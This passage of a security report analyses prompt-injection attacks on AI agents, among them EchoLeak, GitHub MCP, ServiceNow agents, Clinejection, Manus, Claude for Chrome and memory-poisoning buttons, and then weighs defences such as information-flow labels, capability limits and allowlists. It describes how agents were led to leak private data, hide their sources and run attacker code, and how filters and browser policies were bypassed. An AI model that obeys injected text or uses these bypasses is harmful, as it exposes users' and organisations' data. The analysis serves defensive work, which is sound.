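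The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. All four premises failed, one after another.

### From an outside email to an outside server

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's data. It searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, then puts relevant passages into the context of a model, which at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4. Only employees can question Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, so an outsider can put text in a mailbox that Copilot searches.

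Researchers at Aim Security spent about three months working out how Copilot operated, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). The team describes the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). It needed one email, sent from any address. "Zero-click" means that the victim didn't have to click on anything the attacker sent, but they did have to ask Copilot a question, because the email had no effect until Copilot retrieved it.

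The attack first needed Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email. An email about one subject ranks highly only for questions about that subject, so the researchers wrote a long email covering many topics employees ask about. Copilot then placed passages from it in the same context as internal files. Premise 1 failed here in one of its common forms, which is trusting text because it ranked as relevant.

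Microsoft also had a classifier to stop injections before they reached the model. It let the email through. The researchers had written the instructions as though they were for the employee and had not mentioned AI. Ravia considers such text inherently hard to detect because one person could reasonably send it to another. This was another case of premise 1, this time involving trust in text that had passed a filter.

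The model then followed the instructions, so premise 2 failed. It picked out the most sensitive information in its context and put it into a web address in its answer. Aim calls this an *LLM scope violation*, in which instructions from an untrusted source lead the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to open files for it, which is Hardy's confused deputy again. The attack could reach only data in the context, such as the chat history, the files Copilot had retrieved and some preloaded details about the user and the organisation.

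The information still had to leave the company. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public accounts, notes that Copilot could not send email on its own. The retrieval agent in the running example has the same limitation, and a designer might count on it to keep information from leaving. In Copilot, this limitation was the nearest thing to premise 3, because the outside email and the internal files shared one context.

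But Copilot's answers appeared in a browser, which can contact outside servers. Microsoft had anticipated this and used software to remove links to outside sites from the answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. It had the same gap for images, which a browser fetches automatically, without anyone clicking. The model that had read the hostile email could therefore direct a component able to send data out, so premise 3 failed.

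The last barrier was the Copilot page's content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load material. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but various Microsoft services were, and one belonging to Teams would fetch any address it received. The browser sent its request to Teams, which relayed it to the attacker with the secret inside. (The researchers had found a similar relay in SharePoint, but that one required the victim to accept an invitation first.) The policy in effect relied on premise 4, because it treated a request to a Microsoft service as being as safe as the service itself, although an outsider's email had determined what the request contained.

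Copilot normally shows which sources it used. The email also contained an instruction not to cite the email, so the user had no sign that an outsider had influenced the answer. Reddy and Gujral think the victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image.

### What the safeguards guaranteed

Ravia counts four safeguards that the attack bypassed: the classifier, the link filter, the browser policy and the source references. The attack used a different trick against each, so the layers did not fail through a shared weakness. The researchers could find a way past each safeguard in turn, then combine these methods in a single email. That email was almost certain to get past each layer, so the layers' independence gave little protection.

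Microsoft (2025) published an account of its defences against indirect injection a month after the disclosure. It distinguishes *probabilistic* defences, such as classifiers and marked text, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from *deterministic* ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Microsoft says it designs its systems so that a successful injection does no harm, rather than relying on blocking every one. Its separate guidance for developers also recommends assuming that injection is inevitable.

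This is sensible, but EchoLeak shows how narrow a deterministic guarantee can be. The browser policy was deterministic and worked as written. It restricted images to listed sites but couldn't stop those sites from passing a request on to somebody else.

Microsoft also relies on users' consent for some actions. For instance, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. The image request in EchoLeak didn't need the user's approval, because nobody had considered that displaying an answer might require it.

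Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. According to Goldman, Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was very slow for such a flaw. He said the delay was partly due to the time it took to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new kind of problem to them.

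Nobody seems to have used EchoLeak to steal anything. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the company's advisory recorded no exploitation. Aim knew of no exploitation either. However, the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk until shortly before the disclosure.

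### Would tagging the email have stopped it?

The first remedy Reddy and Gujral propose is strict prompt partitioning, a hard separation between trusted and untrusted text. They argue that this could have blocked EchoLeak, and that Copilot should never have placed outside emails directly alongside internal documents. They suggest putting tags around external text and adding a system message that instructs the model to give that text no authority.

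But such tags are only labels within one prompt, and the model may ignore them, so using them to remedy a failure of premise 2 would still depend on premise 2.

Tags might still have made EchoLeak less reliable. But the attack's email looked like ordinary office correspondence, and spotlighting did little against disguised injections on two of three models.

Reddy and Gujral themselves don't expect tagging to stop the leak. Their table maps eight measures to the steps of the attack, and the columns for the scope violation and the zero-click leak matter most here.

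| Measure | Stops the model misusing internal data | Stops the zero-click leak |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged prompt partitioning | Yes | No |
| Internal sources only, by default | Yes | No |
| Restrictions on the format of answers | Yes | No |
| Human approval for external content | Yes | Yes |
| Lists of allowed and forbidden addresses | Not applicable | Yes |
| Strict browser policy | Not applicable | Yes |
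| Signed proxy for images | Not applicable | Yes |
| Monitoring of outgoing data | Not applicable | No |

These entries are predictions. Reddy and Gujral describe the mapping as theoretical in the caption, and it is clear from their limitations section that they ran no experiments, although one sentence in the paper refers to "our tests".

The first row is also confusing. If tagging always prevented the model from misusing internal data, the answer would contain no secret for the browser to leak. The two entries are consistent only if tagging sometimes fails. The "no" is then the more informative entry, because tagging does nothing to stop the link, the image or the relay once the model has obeyed the injected instruction.

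The table's second row conflicts with the paper's own text. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. That seems right, and the table's "no" seems wrong, at least for this attack. Under that restriction, an attacker would need an employee to copy the injected text into an internal document. But the restriction would also interfere with ordinary work. An employee who asks whether a new supplier's quote fits the project budget needs an answer that uses both an outside email and an internal file.

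Apart from human approval, the measures expected to stop the leak all control where the browser can send requests, and none depends on how the model reads the email. Copilot already had one of these measures, a browser policy, so the useful changes would have been a shorter list of permitted sites and a check on which of those sites could act as relays.

### A public issue and a private repository

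Some agents have no barrier between what they read and what they can do. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on an agent connected to GitHub, where developers keep software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an *issue*, such as a bug report, on a public repository.

In the demonstration, a user had connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to a GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. The user asked the agent to look at the open issues in a public repository, one of which contained planted instructions. The agent followed them, read the user's private repositories, and put what it found in a pull request in the public repository, where anyone could see it. The exposed details, which came from an account set up for the test, included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

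GitHub's permissions kept the attacker out of the private repositories, but the attacker didn't need direct access. The user could access both public and private repositories, and the agent could use all of that access for a request that concerned only one kind. Premises 1 and 2 failed when the agent trusted the issue and followed its instructions. Nothing supported premise 3, because a single agent read the outsider's text, had access to the secrets and could publish them.

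Invariant Labs argues that GitHub cannot solve this by patching the server, because the code has no flaw and every tool behaves as intended. Its post reports no response from GitHub.

Claude Desktop asked users to confirm each tool call by default. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers can avoid the attack by checking the agent's actions carefully, but the researchers suspect that many allow everything. A user who read each request would still have to notice that a question about a public project gave the agent no reason to open a private one.

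Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, recommends a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. Because ordinary software enforces the rule, it would have stopped this leak whatever the model did. It would also stop the agent from copying a bug fix from one repository to another when a developer asks for it.

### Agents that recruit other agents

The running example depends on the retrieval agent having no mail tool. In 2025, the security company AppOmni showed how a similar limit failed in Now Assist, part of ServiceNow's software for handling support tickets and other internal requests. Now Assist agents can find and recruit one another when a task requires an ability the first agent lacks.

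Aaron Costello, who led the research, set up a user who could file tickets but could not read other people's. The user filed a ticket with instructions planted in the description. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent read the instructions. It could not edit records, so the system brought in a second agent that could. The contents of a restricted ticket ended up in the user's own ticket, where the user could read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a user an administrator and to email record contents to an outside address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all of these tests.

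Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of the person who starts the interaction, here the administrator, so the instructions in the attacker's ticket ran with the administrator's permissions. The second agent accepted the task because another agent had passed it on (premise 4), and the planted text crossed between them by boundary laundering. Limiting the first agent's tools did not stop the attack, because that agent could get help from one with more tools.

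ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour to AppOmni, said it was intended, and clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was more alarming because it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". By default, the underlying model supports recruitment, agents published to the same channel join the same team, and agents can recruit any published teammate. Many administrators don't know about these defaults.

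ServiceNow can reasonably argue that the feature is meant to let agents recruit one another, and that the attack works only when the agents' tools run without a person's approval. An administrator can require approval for tools that change records or send email, and can put powerful agents on a separate team. Separate teams would not stop an agent from obeying a planted instruction, but they would limit the damage to what the team's own tools can do. However, this defence relies on customers knowing that agents are grouped together by default.

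### From an issue title to a published package

Of these cases, the attack on Cline, an open-source coding assistant, came closest to real harm. In December 2025, its maintainers added an AI agent to sort incoming GitHub issues. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could trigger the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw. Writing as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*, he describes a chain with three main links:

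1. Planted instructions in an issue's title could make the agent run the attacker's code.
2. The agent's environment shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the process that published Cline's nightly test versions. The attacker's code could replace files in that cache.
3. The nightly process would load the replaced files and run them. It had the credentials for publishing Cline, and those credentials also worked for the ordinary releases.

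The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a strong model at the time, and it obeyed in every test that Khan ran on a copy of the repository. One reason may be that the maintainers' software inserted the title directly into their own prompt, so the outsider's words appeared among the maintainers' instructions. Even a model that could tell roles apart perfectly would have had no role marker to distinguish the two.

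The maintainers had allowed the agent to read the code on GitHub but not change it. That looks like a reasonable application of premise 3, but the restriction didn't cover the cache. Premise 4 failed at the next link, where the nightly process accepted files because they came from the project's own cache. After the first link, the chain involved no language model and carried only the injection's effect, so there was no planted instruction for a filter to find.

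Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the service that distributes its command-line tool. A day after the disclosure, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to hold working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

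On 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish an unauthorised version of the tool. It stayed available for about eight hours, and Likhith (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads. The only change was a script that installed another open-source program, OpenClaw. Rizwan reports that the program was legitimate and that nobody accessed users' data, but the intruder could have used the same token to publish something much more harmful.

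The unauthorised release and the injection flaw in the issue-sorting agent are both confirmed, and the intruder probably used that flaw to steal the token. Khan found signs that somebody had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, before the public disclosure, and considers the agent the most obvious way in. But he also calls the initial route unclear, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* states that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened.

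Cline has since stopped using caches in any process that handles publishing credentials. It has also replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that attaches to each release a cryptographic record of the process and source code used to build it. Removing the cache matters at least as much, because the record would expose a release published with a stolen token but would not by itself expose one that the authorised process built from poisoned files.

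### A warning after the code had run

The order of checks can matter as much as their accuracy. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes tests by the security company Salt Labs on Manus, an agent that users can connect to their Gmail accounts. When Salt Labs sent an email with a hidden instruction, Manus warned the user, but Salt Labs concluded that the agent had begun to carry out the instruction and stopped only because a safety mechanism recognised the action as dangerous.

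They then looked for content that the mechanism would recognise too late. An email containing harmless code, disguised in an unusual way, succeeded. Manus ran the code on a server, apparently while trying to decode the content for display, and warned the owner afterwards.

The warning was accurate, but it recorded the problem without preventing it, so it resembles measured boot more than secure boot. The agent that gave the warning also inspected suspicious content with tools that the content could exploit. Like the GitHub agent, Manus did not separate reading untrusted text from acting, so premise 3 was absent. The company behind Manus has fixed the flaw. Salt Labs demonstrated that an outsider's code could run on the server, and the harm it could do would depend on what else the server could reach.

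### Requests that only appeared to come from the user

An attacker can also keep injected text from being ranked low by making it look like the user's own request. Microsoft found companies doing this with the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens an AI assistant with a prefilled prompt, which contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

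The prompt arrives in the user's role because the user did, in a sense, submit it, so better training on roles would not help. An assistant that saves the claim can later retrieve it as one of the user's own preferences. Microsoft has added protections to Copilot and continues to develop them. These were real attempts by businesses, not demonstrations. Microsoft counted the prompts, but it is unknown how many assistants stored the claims or gave different advice because of them.

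An attacker can forge a request without using text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research from July 2026 in which the company Manifold Security examined Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension starts any of nine built-in tasks when it detects a click, but it did not check that a person had clicked. Another extension could therefore forge the click and get Claude to read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar.

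Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical for users who had allowed Claude to act without asking. An attacker has to get the victim to install a hostile extension, which is harder than sending an email. But no injection classifier could have helped, because the instructions Claude followed were Anthropic's own. Claude's extension trusted a signal because of the channel it came through, which is a version of premise 4.

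### Which premises failed

In the table, "no split" means the agent that read the untrusted text also had the authority the attacker wanted. The entries for the summary buttons describe what the prompts were designed to exploit.

| Case | Premise 1: retrieved content is safe | Premise 2: the role marks it as data | Premise 3: a split contains the damage | Premise 4: output is as trustworthy as its source | Outcome |
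|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Failed | Failed | Failed: the browser could send data out | Failed: Teams relayed the request | Demonstration, fixed before disclosure |
| GitHub agent | Failed | Failed | No split | Not involved | Demonstration |
| ServiceNow agents | Failed | Failed | Failed: one agent recruited another | Failed: the second agent accepted the task | Demonstration; ServiceNow called the behaviour intended |
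| Cline | Failed | Failed: the title was part of the maintainers' prompt | Failed: the processes shared a cache | Failed: the release process trusted the cache | Unauthorised release with a harmless addition; injection the probable cause |
| Manus | Failed | Failed | No split | Not involved | Demonstration, fixed |
| Summary buttons | Exploited once the claim is in memory | Exploited: the prompt has the user's role | No split | Not involved | Real attempts, effect unknown |
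| Claude for Chrome | Not involved | Not involved | Not involved | Failed: the extension accepted a forged click | Demonstration |

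## Designs that do not rely on the assumptions

In most of the product failures, the model obeyed text that an attacker had written. A designer can assume the model will do this and ask what ordinary software can still prevent. In the running example, the project notes must stay inside the company even if the contractor's instruction takes over any model that reads it.

Software can track where data came from, limit which capabilities an agent can combine, check each action before it happens, and restrict what leaves the system, but each of these controls has drawbacks.

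### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, copies them to everything derived from that data, and checks them before each consequential action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. Each label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data (integrity) and who may read it (confidentiality).

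Suppose that the contractor can open only their own file in the shared folder. The labels would then be:

| Text | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Nine employees' files | Trusted | Project staff |
| The contractor's file | Untrusted | Project staff and the contractor |
| Summary of all ten files | Untrusted | Project staff |

Under the least-trusted-input rule, the summary is untrusted because one of its inputs is. A matching rule for secrecy allows only people who may read all ten files to read the summary.

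If the assistant were a single agent running FIDES, it would work like this:

1. The main model reads the user's request, so its context starts out trusted.
2. The file tool returns the ten files. The software shows the model the nine trusted ones and replaces the contractor's with the name of a variable.
3. The model asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, to summarise all ten. The software stores the summary in another variable and labels it.
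4. The model calls the mail tool with Maria's address and the name of the summary variable. The software checks the labels, then sends the mail.

At the last step, the trusted-action policy requires that the model chose the tool and the recipient in a trusted context. The permitted-flow policy requires that every recipient already has permission to read the data. Maria is on the project staff, so the email satisfies both policies.

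Unlike CaMeL, which fixes its whole plan in advance, FIDES lets the model read the contractor's file and decide what to do next. Once the model has read the file, FIDES treats its context and every action it then proposes as untrusted. If the contractor's file contains an instruction to email a copy to an outside address, the email fails both policies, even if the model follows the instruction. A company could still let the agent email Maria from an untrusted context, because she already has access to the notes.

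A middle course, similar to Brauchler's datatype gating, is to show the main model only a restricted answer from the quarantined model, such as a yes or no on whether the notes mention a meeting. FIDES records each answer's type in the answer's label, so a policy can allow a yes or no where it would block free text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent carried out 152 injected tasks, not counting cases that the benchmark misjudged. FIDES carried out 21 with its policies switched off and none with them on. Hiding untrusted text therefore prevented most of the injected tasks, and the policies stopped the rest.

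That zero is weak evidence that a company could label its own data correctly, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks use, and a company has no such list. Their recount also excluded some messages that the policies allowed and attacks that only altered text. A contractor who makes the summary omit a budget warning would succeed against this design too.

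The cost was high with that model. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Area | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent, but both agents were under the same policies. The unprotected agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four areas, while FIDES completed 50%. Switching to a better model, the early reasoning model o1, raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

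Some of the loss comes from treating everything in the context as an influence on everything the model writes next. Finer tracking would block less. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes a newer system, Agent-Sentry, that tracks whether untrusted sources influenced the arguments of a sensitive call. But a tracker that has to estimate what influenced a model can be wrong.

### Labels in products

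The assistant in the running example has three agents, so its labels must also pass between agents. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a prototype that carries them in the metadata of MCP tool calls and results. If the agents in the job-applicant attack by Peters-Gill and colleagues had exchanged labels this way and applied them to their own contexts, the labels on the notification agent's request would have marked it as containing untrusted text and listed who was allowed to see the applicants' data. The agent's software could then have let the message to Julie through, if she was on the list, and blocked the extra email.

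The same prototype would stop the attack on the GitHub agent. It labels an issue in a public repository as untrusted and the contents of a private repository as private, and an agent that has read both can't post in public. Labels are less restrictive than Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session, because an agent can still work across several private repositories. However, the GitHub server labels everything in a private repository as trusted, so the design still relies on premise 1 if a contractor can write there.

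Labels can also catch leaks that involve no attacker. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer the unanswered emails in an inbox. One is from Priya and contains unreleased sales figures, and another is from Marco, who is curious about sales. After the agent has read both, only Alex may read what it writes, because {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The software therefore stops and asks before sending Marco a reply.

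FIDES has been available to developers since May 2026 as an experimental part of Microsoft's Agent Framework. One serious limitation, listed in Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), is that it treats data from any unlabelled tool as trusted and public. A developer who forgets to label the file-reading tool has no protection from the contractor's file and gets no warning. Microsoft is considering the opposite default, which would be safer but would block a lot of work until developers labelled every tool.

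### Limits on combined powers

A simpler approach is to remove one of the agent's capabilities. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. If the agent isn't exposed to untrusted content, it never reads a hostile document. If it lacks one of the other two, it may still obey such a document, but it either has no private data to steal or can't send the data anywhere.

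Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, turned a similar idea into a design limit. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. A task that needs all three requires supervision, such as a person approving the agent's actions. Because the third property includes changes as well as communication, the rule also covers deleted files and unwanted payments.

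However, useful agents often need all three. In the running example, the user asked the assistant to email a summary of private notes, including one by an outside contractor. The assistant can't do this without reading the notes, and the summary would be incomplete if it skipped the contractor's. Removing the mail tool is the least disruptive option, because the assistant can still draft the message for the user to send. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, also considers the outgoing channel the easiest power to restrict. But removing it would eliminate most of the assistant's value to a company that bought it to handle mail overnight.

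The Rule of Two also has to apply to the whole system. The retrieval agent can read private data and untrusted text but can't send anything, and the mail agent can send private data but never opens an outsider's file. Each seems to comply on its own, but the assistant as a whole has all three properties. A memory store can combine the properties of separate sessions in the same way.

An agent with only two of the three can also be dangerous. Cline's issue-sorting agent read text from strangers and could run commands. It didn't hold the publishing credentials, but the attack still reached them.

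Labels are a less drastic way to apply the same idea. The agent keeps all its tools, and the software blocks only the call that would combine private data, untrusted text and an outside recipient. That software may not exist yet for people who connect tools from several makers themselves. Willison advises them to avoid the combination, since no single vendor can control it.

### Containment at the point of action

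A system can also leave its agents' conclusions unchecked and check only the actions they attempt. The four-agent pipeline built by Safin and colleagues is a useful test of this approach because one of the two attacks, memory poisoning, compromised the reviewing agent every time.

In the protected version of the pipeline, the Executor acted only if two checks passed. One required a token, a signed approval for a single task. The signature works roughly like this:

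*s* = HMAC(*k*, *m*),

where *m* is the approval, including the task, the resources it covers and a number that is valid only once, and *k* is a secret key. The Executor recomputes *s* and rejects the token if the result differs. Someone without the key can't forge an approval, change what it covers or use it twice.

The signature is calculated from only the key and the message. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the key approved that exact message, but not that the approval was sound or that the right party held the key. This is why the token check did not stop the attacker once they had the key.

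The other check, the separate policy, stopped the unsafe tasks without reading the approval's wording or the retrieved document. In the running example, such a policy might allow the mail agent to send project material only to project staff. Nothing the contractor wrote about the distribution list would then affect the result.

Safin and colleagues compared the token with the policy using only one random seed, but used three for their other results. In most trials, they derived the policy from the same safety labels they used to grade the results, so its perfect score shows only that the software enforced the policy. They then wrote a second policy without using the labels, and it matched the labels on all 60 tasks. This is better evidence, but the same team wrote both the policy and the tasks, and the tasks involved only 13 types of action. An office assistant's users will want things that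 nobody listed in advance, such as sending the notes to a new supplier.

The Validator, not these checks, caused the pipeline to block many legitimate tasks. Under memory poisoning, which bypassed the Validator's judgement, the pipeline blocked none. When a retrieved document contained a forged approval, the pipeline blocked 59% of legitimate tasks without the checks and 49% with them. The checks can't explain this improvement, since they can only refuse what the Validator has already approved. The Validator's behaviour varied so much between seeds that the 95% interval for the 49% runs from 28% to 70%.

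### Allowed destinations and restricted formats

To steal data, an attack that gets past every other defense must still send the data out of the system. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ChatGPT users in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests for this reason. OpenAI states that injections can still appear in what ChatGPT reads and affect its answers. The mode is optional and aimed at people at higher risk, so Willison infers that the default settings don't give robust protection against a determined attacker.

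Lists of allowed destinations are easy to enforce and easy to get wrong. Willison has collected several failures besides EchoLeak:

- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, could contact only listed sites, but Anthropic's own service was on the list. An attacker with an account there could have the agent upload the victim's files to it.
- Salesforce's list still included a domain that had expired. Researchers registered it and received the data.
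- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. Opening such a message could load an outside image and leak data with the request.

In each case the software correctly enforced a rule that approved an address, but nobody had checked who could read what was sent there. For the mail agent, a list of named colleagues would be safer than allowing any company address, because one of those addresses might be a mailing list with outside members.

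Restricting the form of a request has limits too. Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. This prevented the model from composing an address with a secret in it. Ayush Paul got around the rule with a site of prepared links. The model's path through them revealed the user's name, home city and employer. A choice among *n* links reveals up to log₂ *n* bits, so one choice among 26 links can reveal a letter, and ten such choices can reveal a ten-letter name. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

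Yes-or-no answers in FIDES add up in the same way. Each carries at most one bit, so a hundred answers can carry up to a hundred bits. Even one bit can do harm if it decides whether the client receives the notes.

### Whether people notice a bad request

Many designs leave the hardest decisions to the user. The best evidence on how well this works is an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid developers, which Willison reported in August 2026. Partway through a session with a coding agent, the testers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it.

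They may have been less careful than they would be with their own employer's systems. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making auto mode, its automatic alternative to human approval, the default for most Claude Code plans. But people would have to do far better in practice for human approval to work as a main defence, and an email to a plausible wrong address is much harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command.

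Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the same commands. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. If the attempts were independent, this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals but wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that it could recognise a malicious software package presented as a routine part of running a project's tests. Auto mode is more likely than a tired reviewer to stop an attack, but it relies on a classifier and so cannot guarantee that it will.

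Asking users for approval less often might make them more careful. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to reduce the number of requests. In its system, PRUDENTIA, the model is given the policies and plans around them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document once. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email and the agent does all ten without asking again.

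That is convenient when the email is legitimate, but if it is malicious, one careless click makes the attacker's text trusted and the policies stop protecting against it. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would reject harmful requests, without testing this. Given the 13.6% figure, that assumption is the weakest part of the design. Asking people a more specific question may help. Microsoft's prototype can list the people who would gain access to a message, which is easier to judge than whether an agent may use a mail tool.

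### What strict controls cost

People who favour training models to resist injections argue that strict controls make agents much less useful. Wang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. Of 41 defences published by October 2025, 34 could not handle tasks in which the agent has to choose its actions from what it reads. In their own tests, Progent, a policy-based defence, stopped nearly all attempts to switch the agent to another tool, but the agent completed fewer than 30% of the tasks. Progent also did little against attacks that corrupted the agent's reasoning without changing its choice of tool.

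These tests used only GPT-4o mini and did not include FIDES or CaMeL. Task Shield, which uses another model to supervise the agent, was the slowest defence, at about three times the normal running time. Runs with Progent were faster than runs with no defence, mostly because they ended early without completing the task.

Defenders of enforced controls reply that only these controls give guarantees. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because that is a failing grade in web security. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that enforced controls have cut task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, but they dispute how researchers measure this loss. They argue that researchers usually compare a protected agent that may never ask for help with an unprotected one that acts as if a person had approved everything. A careful company, they say, would make the unprotected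 agent ask before every consequential action. The table compares the agents on that basis, using o3-mini.

| Agent | Approvals needed over all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that always asks | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

With unlimited approvals, the first three completed similar shares of the tasks. The label checks therefore save work for a company that would otherwise require approval for everything, but add work for one that would have let the agent run unsupervised.

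How much these designs limit an agent depends on the task. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks and found that the right actions depended on what the agent read in only 5% of the office tasks, but in 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. Enforced controls work well when the right actions don't depend on what the agent reads. In a web benchmark where the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, PRUDENTIA blocked every attack, needed no approvals, and completed at least as many tasks as an ordinary agent, partly because injected text no longer distracted the model. Wang and colleagues would object that benchmarks contain too few tasks where the right actions do depend on what the agent reads, and they are probably right.

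The guarantees also hold only if the labels and policies are correct and the software has no faults. FIDES and PRUDENTIA both treat tool descriptions as trusted, so neither protects against a poisoned one. Engineers can still inspect and correct a label or policy, whereas nobody can list every wording that would fool a model. Enforcement is most justified for actions that can't be undone, such as a payment or an email to an outsider. Training is still valuable against the false summaries and bad advice that enforcement lets through. More capable models have also made the strict designs more practical.

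### What the official guidance recommends

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre favours enforcement. David C advises designers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model, and to assume that an injection could do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. Marking untrusted text is worthwhile as an extra obstacle. Designers should not rely on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can always reword the injection, and buyers should be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether.

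OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, ranks prompt injection first among the risks of LLM applications. Its list also includes *excessive agency*, which means giving an agent more capability or permission than it needs. For example, an assistant that writes only to project staff has excessive agency if its mail tool can write to anyone. In February 2026, OWASP published a guide to building secure MCP servers, which Safin and colleagues cite among the guidance that recommends testing systems in practice.

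David C also recommends keeping detailed logs, if necessary of everything the model reads and writes, and paying attention to failed tool calls. Attackers usually need several tries to refine an injection, so failed calls may be the first sign of an attack. Enforced controls make these attempts easier to detect, because when the software refuses to send the project notes to an unknown address, it also leaves a record that something in the folder prompted the request.
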